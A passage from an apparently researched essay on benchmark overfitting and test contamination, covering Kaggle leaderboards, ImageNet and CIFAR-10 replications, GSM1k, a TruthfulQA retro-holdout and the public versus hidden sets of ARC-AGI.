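The same applies, less strongly, to a remedy that Toledo and colleagues propose, which is to let an agent submit its top three programs by validation score and keep the best test result. This would raise the agent's medal rate by about 10 points. Kaggle gives human participants a smaller version of this advantage. In the ultrasound contest, for example, each team could select two entries, and the better private score counted.

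### Noise in the agents' validation scores

Toledo and colleagues described the loss as systematic overfitting. A year later, largely the same team revised this explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the validation scores were unreliable because the agents computed the scores themselves. Each program could split the data differently, so a mediocre one could win with a lucky split. Some programs also had bugs that produced perfect validation scores.

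In the new system, the researchers divided the labelled data once:

1. The agents train their models on 80% of the data.
2. A separate program scores each model on another 10%. The agents see the score but not the answers, and the search builds on the models that score well.
3. The last 10% plays no part in the search and serves only to choose the final model.

They tested this on 30 competitions and ranked each result among the human participants, with 100 meaning first place. Agents that scored themselves averaged 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. Agents with the fixed evaluation averaged 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 points. These scores measure rank, so they can't be compared directly with the medal rates in the earlier study.

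Choosing the final model on the 10% that guided the search gave only marginally different results from choosing it on the unseen 10%, and test results kept improving either way. If the agents had been overfitting to the part that guided the search, choosing on it should have given worse results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline, although they expect that real overfitting could appear when agents have more computing power.

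This distinction is partly a matter of wording, since picking a program for its lucky validation score is selection bias. A fixed split reduces this bias because programs tested on the same items share much of their luck, as similar prompts do. The new system also prevented bugs, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing the bias.

### How fine a choice the public items can support

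The Allstate competition had 24,532 submissions, and many must have differed only slightly from the one before. Participants made choices at least as fine as Kooklan's, but on a test set hundreds of times larger. The important quantity is the size of the differences relative to the error in measuring them.

The difference between two systems' scores on the same test depends only on the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the systems are equally good and disagree on a share d of n items, the difference has a standard error of √(d/n). For two systems that disagree on 10% of items, this is 0.13 points on Allstate's 59,657 public items and 2.0 points on the reasoning contest's 250. Harsh Patel's leading submissions in the reasoning contest were 0.4 points apart, which is a fifth of a standard error there but would be three standard errors in the Allstate competition.

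A small public set can still help in choosing between submissions with very different scores. For example, 250 problems are enough to detect a difference of eight points, like the one between v6_7 and Patel's better submissions. But Kooklan estimates that a late correction needed an effect of about 0.011 to 0.017 on the public score to stand out from chance, and most of the late corrections he kept had effects of 0.002 to 0.004. He puts the probability that a correction of that size really helps at only 60 to 70%.

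A larger test set reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove a real difference between the public and private parts when the split isn't random, as in the competition on floor surfaces. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such differences may be a more pressing problem for machine learning than the reuse of test sets. The AssetOpsBench Challenge had only 22 scenarios, and they were split by hand-matching instead of at random. Its drop in planning scores could have come from chance, from the way teams chose and tuned their entries, or, equally plausibly, from harder hidden scenarios. A random split would have left only the first two explanations.

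## Test sets rebuilt after publication: ImageNet, GSM8K and TruthfulQA

Many benchmarks have no hidden set because their makers published every question and answer. To check whether scores on such a benchmark are inflated, researchers can build a new test set by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as possible. They then compare existing systems' scores on the old and new items. Developers can't have tuned those systems on the new items, so the new set serves as a hidden set.

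The old and new items don't come from a random split, as the two parts of most Kaggle test sets do. People who write or collect items years later may make them harder without noticing, and every system would then score lower on the new ones, just as if it had overfitted to the old ones.

### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were the leading tests of image classification in the 2010s. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and ships, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes. After researchers had tuned models on both for almost a decade, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced a new test set for each.

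For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from. Two of them labelled the images, following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. They asked at least ten paid online workers to pick the images that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency, and images with a high selection frequency tend to be easy to recognise. For each class, they estimated how selection frequencies were distributed among the original images and chose ten new images to match that distribution.

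Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain these drops, since a score on 10,000 images has a 95% margin of error of at most one point. The table shows six of the models, and the text below explains its last column.

| Model | Original (%) | New (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, original and new | Shift in z |
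|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1, 1 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23, 24 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31, 31 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1, 3 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21, 21 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64, 64 | 0.31 |

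The models' ranking hardly changed. The few swaps at the top of the ImageNet list were between models less than a point apart.

### Why Recht and colleagues blamed difficulty

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

original score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is how much a model's score rose from adaptive overfitting, meaning tuning that raised accuracy on the particular images in the original test. The distribution gap is the model's accuracy on images collected the old way minus its accuracy on images collected the new way.

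Separating these two gaps requires comparing scores across a series of models. The newest models generally lost the least accuracy. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drops, they should have lost the most, because they came out of years of additional tuning on the same test images. Each extra percentage point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

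A harder test can produce the same pattern by itself, so this argument needs care. Recht and colleagues sketch a model, much like item response theory, that gives each classifier a skill and each image a difficulty. Each accuracy corresponds to a z, the point on a normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% corresponds to 0 and 84% to about 1. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, every model's z falls by the same amount, and strong models lose fewer percentage points only because they are close to 100%.

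The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely. The drops in the table range from 2.9 to 12.5 points, but the shifts in z are nearly identical. A uniform increase in difficulty is therefore enough to explain why newer models lost less, and there is no sign that additional tuning hurt their accuracy. On ImageNet the shift is slightly larger for the newer models, so they could have overfit slightly.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out overfitting that inflates every model's score by about the same amount. Testing for that would take a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first. Kaggle's private leaderboards mostly meet this condition, and they showed little overfitting.

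The best evidence for the difficulty explanation comes from two further test sets that Recht and colleagues drew from the same Flickr images. In the main set, the average selection frequency was 0.73, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original. When they accepted only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average was 0.85 and the drop was 3.2 points. When they took the ten most frequently selected images in each class, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. Nobody had tuned a model on any of these images, so the rule for choosing them alone moved scores by about 14 points.

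### A matching error that made the new images harder

The main set was meant to match the original in selection frequency, so the large drop in accuracy remained puzzling. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to statistical bias in the matching process (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020).

With only about ten workers per image, the measured selection frequency depends partly on chance. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out confusing images, but the new Flickr images were unfiltered and included many. If eight out of ten workers select a Flickr image, it may well be a confusing image whose measured frequency is high by chance. An ImageNet image with the same measured frequency is more likely to be clear. Matching on measured frequency therefore selects Flickr images that are harder than their frequencies suggest.

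Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. Someone who flips every coin ten times will find a few fair coins that land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but each still has only a one-half chance of landing heads on the next flip. The best of several scores on a public subset is too high for the same reason.

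They also calculate the size of the effect in a simplified case, where both distributions of true selection frequencies are beta distributions. If n workers rate each image, the share of properly matched images in the rebuilt set is n / (n + α + β), where α and β are the parameters of the Flickr distribution. The rest look like unfiltered Flickr images. With α = β = 2, these would make up 29% of the rebuilt set with ten workers per image and 9% with forty.

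Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image in both sets to forty new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although Recht and colleagues had measured a slightly higher frequency for the new images. Reweighting the new images to match the originals on these more accurate measurements cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the remaining noise in the measurements cut it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

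The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting or from some other difference between the old and new images, and Engstrom and colleagues can't tell which. Unless another difference made the new images easier, overfitting accounts for no more than a few points after nearly a decade of tuning on ImageNet.

### GSM1k: new school mathematics problems

Exposure to test data was a minor concern for image classifiers of that period, which learned from fixed training sets, but it is a central concern for language models. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K, including the test set, have been public since OpenAI released them in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues built a private counterpart, GSM1k, at the data company Scale AI and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

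1. Paid writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote new problems with the same number. They weren't allowed to use language models.
2. Reviewers checked each problem, and other workers solved it without seeing the answer. The researchers discarded a problem if the two answers differed.
3. After a further audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained.
4. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the researchers removed some to match the sizes of the answers. This left 1,205.

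The researchers tested 63 models on both sets. The standard error of a gap is about 2 points for a model with 50% accuracy and 1 point for a model with 93%. The last column comes from a second run, with a different answer format and with worked examples that didn't come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Gap (points) | Gap with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
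| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest gap between a model's GSM8K and GSM1k scores was 8 points. An earlier version of the GSM1k paper gave 13, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) still repeats that figure. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps close to zero.

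The gap for an individual model depended heavily on the prompt. DeepSeekMath 7B's gap was −3.1 points with the first prompt and 6.4 with the second. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, which suggests that the lower score reflected how well the model followed the answer format. Averaged over all 63 models, the gap was 2.1 points with the first prompt and 1.5 with the second.

### Was GSM1k harder?

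To check that GSM1k matched GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a second check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. This suggests GSM1k is no harder, but with so few people and problems, the check could easily have missed a moderate difference.

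The third check used models that predate GSM8K and so can't have seen it. They scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence that the sets are equally hard, because the scores were near zero and couldn't have dropped much even on a much harder test. GPT-2, for example, got less than 1% of either set right.

The newer models' scores are better evidence against the objection that GSM1k is simply harder. If it were, equally strong models would lose about the same amount. Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 70B had nearly equal scores on GSM8K, but Math-Shepherd lost 6 points more with the first prompt and almost 11 more with the second. The leading models' closeness to 100% doesn't explain their small losses either. On the z scale, an increase in difficulty large enough to explain Yi-6B-Chat's loss would have lowered GPT-4o's score by about 3 points, but it fell by 0.2.

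This rules out a uniform increase in difficulty, but not a subtler mismatch. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a way to detect contamination from a model's internal activations, notes that GSM1k could be harder in some respect that nobody matched, or that models could have overfitted to GSM8K's surface conventions. For instance, if the new problems used less standard wording, small models such as Math-Shepherd might lose more accuracy than large ones. *Excess Separability* suggests checking whether a classifier can distinguish the two sets using only superficial features. Accuracy near 50% would indicate that the matching worked.

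### How much of the gap is memorisation?

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that models had trained on GSM8K's test problems by measuring the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the problems' text. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract labels this figure r², but the p-value fits a correlation of 0.36. Likelihood rank would then account for only about 13% of the variation in gap rank.

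Several models did not fit this pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models assigned the problems high probabilities but had almost no gap. Their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, so a little exposure doesn't always raise a score.

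Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on problems written to resemble GSM8K's, or have kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. Keeping the best-scoring version is a form of selection bias that can't be detected by inspecting the training data.

The leading models could have small gaps even if they had seen the test, because a model that can already solve 93% of the problems can gain at most 7 points from memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation over cleaner training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and they find it unlikely that the company took special care with just its largest model.

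### A retrospective holdout for TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, such as the belief that bathing in tomato juice removes the smell of a skunk. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) rebuilt part of the benchmark and set a formal standard for how closely the new questions had to match the originals. They call the new set a retro-holdout, meaning one created after the original that could pass for a random sample from the same source.

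They could not rebuild the whole benchmark. TruthfulQA's makers had written many of its questions to defeat a particular version of GPT-3, discarding those it answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. Haimes and colleagues therefore restricted themselves to the questions in the "Misconceptions" category that had not gone through this filter. For each new question, they drew an original one at random and wrote another on a similar topic with a similar structure, without help from language models. They kept revising the new set until it passed four tests:

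- **Difficulty.** Three models from before TruthfulQA's release scored within about 3 points of each other's results on the two sets.
- **Machine classification.** A language model trained to tell old questions from new ones was right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
- **Human judgement.** People looked for the one new question among three and found it 31.3% of the time, slightly less often than by guessing.
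- **Similarity of meaning.** The questions in the new set were about as similar to one another as those in the original.

Haimes and colleagues then tested twenty models, which scored up to 16 points higher on the original questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. They conclude that developers are "undeniably" gaming the benchmark, using "gaming" to mean any process that raises scores without improving practical performance.

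The tests don't support such a firm conclusion. Passing a test means only that there was no significant difference, and two of the three comparisons of difficulty had margins of 7 to 8 points, so they could have missed a real difference of several points. Some of the final agreement may also be luck, because the set was revised until it passed, which repeats the problem with ImageNet's selection frequencies. The similarity test returned a p-value of 6.7%, just above the 5% threshold for failure.

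The older models were also much weaker than GPT-4. Haimes and colleagues point out that a primary school pupil might do equally badly on exams in secondary school and university mathematics. They tried to make up for this by giving the older models worked examples and several guesses. But TruthfulQA was written first, when all the well-known misconceptions were still available. If the new questions use more obscure ones, a knowledgeable model might score lower on them than on the originals, while a weak model would do badly on both.

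Even so, a gap of 11 to 16 points would require a large mismatch, so some inflation seems likely. GPT-4 could well have a gap on TruthfulQA but none on GSM8K, because a capable model can work out an arithmetic answer it hasn't memorised, whereas answering a question about a misconception depends more on having come across the right answer.

Haimes and colleagues also applied their tests to 50 published GSM1k problems. A classifier could distinguish these from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance. However, the final version of the GSM1k paper says that the list of 50 in an earlier version mistakenly included problems from an unfinished draft of the dataset. The test probably used that list, so its result is weak evidence about the final 1,205 problems.

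### Altered tasks for current models

The GSM1k results end in July 2024, and the new TruthfulQA questions suit only models trained on data from before 2024. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports how more recent models perform on MaxxBench, which alters 89 tasks from the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE. MaxxBench changes each task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

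These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are at least twice their standard errors, which are at most about 7 points. But the objection about difficulty is stronger here than for GSM1k, because MaxxBench was designed to change the tasks, not match them. An unusual requirement could cause a model to fail even if it had never seen the original tasks. Results from models known not to have seen them would help settle this.

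*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) compares models trained from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. The copies raised scores on the original problems, but when the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, even the most heavily exposed models did no better than the baseline. Since exposed and unexposed models faced the same altered problems, a change in difficulty can't explain the lost advantage. Fresh or altered problems can therefore reveal exposure, although a drop in a commercial model's score may still have another cause.

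### Are rankings sturdier than scores?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, because accuracies rarely carry over even to a similar dataset. Besides the ImageNet results, he cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that was designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

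The difficulty model shows why this can happen. If a new test is harder for every model, each model's z falls by the same amount and the order stays the same. Exposure can change the order because it can raise one model's score without raising another's. The ImageNet models had mostly been trained on the same images, whereas each company now assembles its own training data. Hardt accepts that this threatens rankings too, since a worse model may have been better prepared for the test.

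The 63 models ranked in broadly the same order on GSM1k as on GSM8K, with GPT-4o first and the same models at the bottom on both. But Math-Shepherd fell from 12th place on GSM8K to 20th on GSM1k.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers gave base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce other test questions and their answers word for word, including 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. ERNIE had the highest average score of four models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered its average to 68.6%, the lowest of the four.

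This reversal exaggerates how much ERNIE's score depended on memorisation, because the model could presumably have solved some of the reproduced problems anyway. Its GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only about 20% of the problems still counted. It therefore solved about 86% of the problems it had not reproduced, compared with 92% of those it had. It may also have memorised some of the problems that still counted, since the researchers looked only for exact matches. ERNIE's real place in the ranking remains uncertain, and testing on new problems would be a better way to find it.

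*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes equalizing models' preparation for a benchmark, rather than trying to remove it, by giving every model the same additional training on data for the benchmark's task before testing. The paper reports that rankings from different benchmarks, which otherwise often conflict, then agree more closely. The method measures how well a model can perform after further training, so it suits developers who plan to adapt a model to their own task, but it doesn't show users how well the model will perform as released.

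## ARC-AGI: three ways of dividing a benchmark

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks in which each puzzle has its own hidden rule. AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded in 2024, now runs the series. Each version has a public subset, a semi-private set that the foundation uses to test commercial models, and a fully private set for competitions on Kaggle.

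The relation between the public and hidden parts changed with each version. The ARC-AGI-1 sets were meant to be equally hard but were not calibrated. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation matched the difficulty of the sets by testing the tasks on people. For ARC-AGI-3, it deliberately made the public part different from the hidden parts.

A task in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and one or more test grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second and apply it to each test grid, with two attempts allowed. The rules require only ideas that small children have, such as objects, simple geometry and counting. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

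### ARC-AGI-1: unmatched sets

In 2024, the foundation opened a leaderboard for systems that use the internet, including commercial models. It scored them on the 400 public evaluation tasks and checked the results against a new semi-private set of 100 tasks. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives both scores for five systems. That December, the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on both sets, at two levels of computing power, and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

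The table adds the standard error of each gap and the shift in z. As in the ImageNet comparison, this shift should be about equal for all systems if the semi-private tasks are uniformly harder.

| System | Public (%) | Semi-private (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error | Shift in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | 39 | 17 | 22 | 5.3 | 0.67 |
| Greenblatt | 42 | 43 | −1 | 5.5 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 14 | 7 | 4.4 | 0.27 |
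| GPT-4o | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| o3 preview, less computing | 82.8 | 75.7 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.25 |
| o3 preview, more computing | 91.5 | 87.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.22 |

Only icecuber's gap clearly exceeds sampling error, at about four standard errors. None of the others reaches two.

The foundation concluded from the first five pairs that the public tasks seemed easier, and listed four possible reasons. The sets are small, which allows for sampling error. The models may have been trained on the public tasks, since the solutions are on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers may have overfitted their systems to the public examples. Nobody had calibrated the difficulty, and Chollet had written the public set first.

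A uniform difference in difficulty fits most of the table. The three plain language models and both versions of o3 have shifts between 0.22 and 0.30, although their public scores range from 8% to 91.5%. With a standard error of about 0.2 for each shift, this close agreement is partly luck. Exposure could also explain these shifts, but it would have had to raise the public scores of very different models by similar amounts on this scale. OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, which is separate from the 400 evaluation tasks.

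Ryan Greenblatt's system counts slightly against both explanations. It had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each task and chose the most promising ones. A shift of 0.27 would have lowered its score from 42% on the public tasks to about 32% on the semi-private tasks, but it scored 43% on the latter. If GPT-4o had memorised many public answers, the system should have done better on the public tasks. The difference between 43% and the expected 32% is about two standard errors, so it may be chance.

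A shift of 0.27 doesn't fully explain Icecuber's result, since it would have left the program at 29% instead of 17%. Icecuber won the first Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. It isn't a language model, so it can't have picked up answers from web text. Its operations may suit the public tasks particularly well, or those tasks may be easier to solve by brute-force search. The evidence suggests that its public score is the unusual one, because it scored about 20% on the fully private set in 2020, close to its later semi-private score.

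### ARC-AGI-2: sets matched by human testing

The foundation promised in 2024 that a future version would have calibrated sets. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has 120 tasks in each of its public, semi-private and private evaluation sets, along with a larger public training set. The foundation calibrated the evaluation sets by testing more than 400 people, none with special training, in large sessions.

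1. Between two and ten people attempted each task, with two attempts at each answer.
2. The foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved independently.
3. It balanced the evaluation sets so that their tasks were similarly difficult.

A small number of testers can't measure the difficulty of a single task precisely. If eight people try a task and half of them solve it, the success rate has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Averaging over 120 such tasks reduces this to 1.6 points if the attempts are independent, so the method can match the difficulty of whole sets much better than that of individual tasks. But it matches difficulty for people, and a task that people find easy may be hard for a model.

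*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that scored 76.11% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The solver collected up to 29 candidate answers to each task from three companies' models, which worked from text, from slightly distorted pictures, or by writing code. Three further model calls then reviewed the reasoning behind all the candidates and ranked the two most likely answers.

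Land had tuned the mix of candidates and the judges' settings on the public set, so one would expect some overfitting. He takes the gap of only 3.2 points as a sign that there was little. But with 120 tasks in each set, the gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so it is also compatible with several points of overfitting.

The two runs also differed in ways unrelated to the tasks. On the semi-private set, the foundation used a mode of OpenAI's API that retains no data, to prevent leaks. That mode disabled tool calls, so models had to write each program in a single attempt, without running it and improving it based on the result. OpenAI's API was also unstable at the time, and Land believes the repeated failures caused the solver to lose some of its candidates. The semi-private run cost $38.99 per task, compared with $19.69 for the public one.

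These handicaps would have lowered the semi-private score even if both sets were equally hard and Land had tuned nothing. Separating their effect from that of overfitting would require another run on the public set under the same restrictions.

As a second check, Land's solver scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, and he says he used no ARC-AGI-1 tasks in designing the solver. But he did use the ARC-AGI-2 training set, which, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, includes tasks imported from ARC-AGI-1. He was already familiar with the general style of the semi-private tasks, although the tasks themselves were new to him.

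### Training on masses of similar tasks

Matching the public and hidden sets makes a gap in scores between them easier to interpret, but it also makes the hidden tasks more predictable. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can do well on hidden tasks it has never seen because it has trained on many similar ones, which they call a new form of overfitting.

The foundation describes how a company could bring this about in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third version:

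1. A model invents new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks its answers.
3. The company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. The cycle starts again, and can eventually cover millions of tasks.

A model trained this way may have already practised tasks similar to most of the hidden ones. Its public and hidden scores would then rise together, so the gap between them would not show that it had practised.

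The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or by accident. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI represents each colour by a number, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless correctly identified 3 as green ("Target is Green (3)") and 6 as magenta.

This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material. But the color code appears in public ARC-AGI material, so a model could learn it without training on invented tasks or seeing any hidden ones. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help much in finding a rule. The foundation acknowledges that it can't measure how much such training has raised scores.

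Some developers openly train on invented tasks. The team NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, using large amounts of synthetic data. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next year with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain these scores, because the systems ran offline on tasks that the foundation does not send to commercial APIs. Whether a high score gained by practising on similar tasks counts as overfitting depends on what the benchmark is for. Such a score shows skill at ARC-AGI puzzles, but the foundation wants to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

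### ARC-AGI-3: public games that differ on purpose

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels, which build on one another.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, then

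level score = (h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation caps the credit for taking fewer actions than the person. Later levels count more, and the final score is the average over all games.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed it the first time they encountered it. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. This testing ensured that people could solve every game, but not that the sets were equally hard. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the public games are easier for both people and AI, and share few mechanics with the hidden ones.

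The foundation did this to make the public games an enjoyable introduction and to prevent developers from preparing for the hidden games by training on similar ones. It also required every game to differ from the others. As a practical test, its own developers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

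Developers can use an unrepresentative public set to find bugs but not to predict their hidden score. Such a set also makes the gap between public and hidden scores hard to interpret, because even an untuned system may do worse on the hidden games if they require different skills from the public ones.

It isn't clear which set is harder. The March paper described the public games as easier, but the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy now describes them as harder and gives no reason for the change. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, which fits the March paper's description. With so few games, however, the standard error of this gap could be as large as 7 points, so one model can't settle the question.

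### How closely the two scores must agree

Under the same policy, the foundation rejects an outside developer's result if the public and semi-private scores are too far apart. The largest gap allowed differs between versions because the sets differ in difficulty. The last column of the table gives the largest possible standard error of a gap.

| Version | Public subset | Semi-private set | Set the policy calls easier | Accepted difference (points) | Largest standard error |
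|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 tasks | 100 tasks | Public | 10 | 5.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | Neither, closely matched | 3 | 6.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | Semi-private | 15 | 12.1 |

ARC-AGI-2's three-point limit is too tight for sets of this size. If the tasks were split at random, a system with a true accuracy of 75% on both sets would have a gap of more than three points between its scores about 60% of the time by chance. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this variation, but it would have to remove about 70% of the variance to bring the standard error of the gap down to three points. In the software agent tests described earlier, using past results removed that much variance only when the same agent was run again without changes. Land's gap of 3.2 points is just outside the limit, although the foundation lists his score as verified.

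If the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 are harder by 0.27, as the earlier table suggests, a system scoring around 50% would have an expected gap of about 11 points. It would exceed the ten-point limit roughly half the time, even without overfitting.

### Perfect scores on the public games

The foundation never reports scores on the public games on its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves, without any understanding of the games. The public games have no written answer key, but anyone can play them until they find a good solution, so publishing the games amounts to publishing the answers.

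Developers have since reached nearly the same score with real AI systems. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes a program that simulates the game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games.

Selection bias may account for part of that score. Zeng and colleagues first ran Opus 4.8 on every game, then ran Fable 5 on the games that had scored below 80, and counted the higher of the two results for each. This rule can only raise the total. It also requires access to the scores, which a system playing a hidden game for the first time wouldn't have.

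*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested several versions of an agent that can write and run code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that checked its simulation against past observations completed every public level and scored about 99%. At the highest reasoning setting, a simpler version that kept its theory of the game in ordinary text also completed them all, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

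The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how far the harness can move a score.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Games | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | Semi-private | 7.78 |
| Official harness, July 2026 | Public | 13.33 |
| OpenAI's harness | Public | 38.3 |
| Schema | Public | 95.35 |
| Rodionov's coding agent with checks | Public | About 99 |

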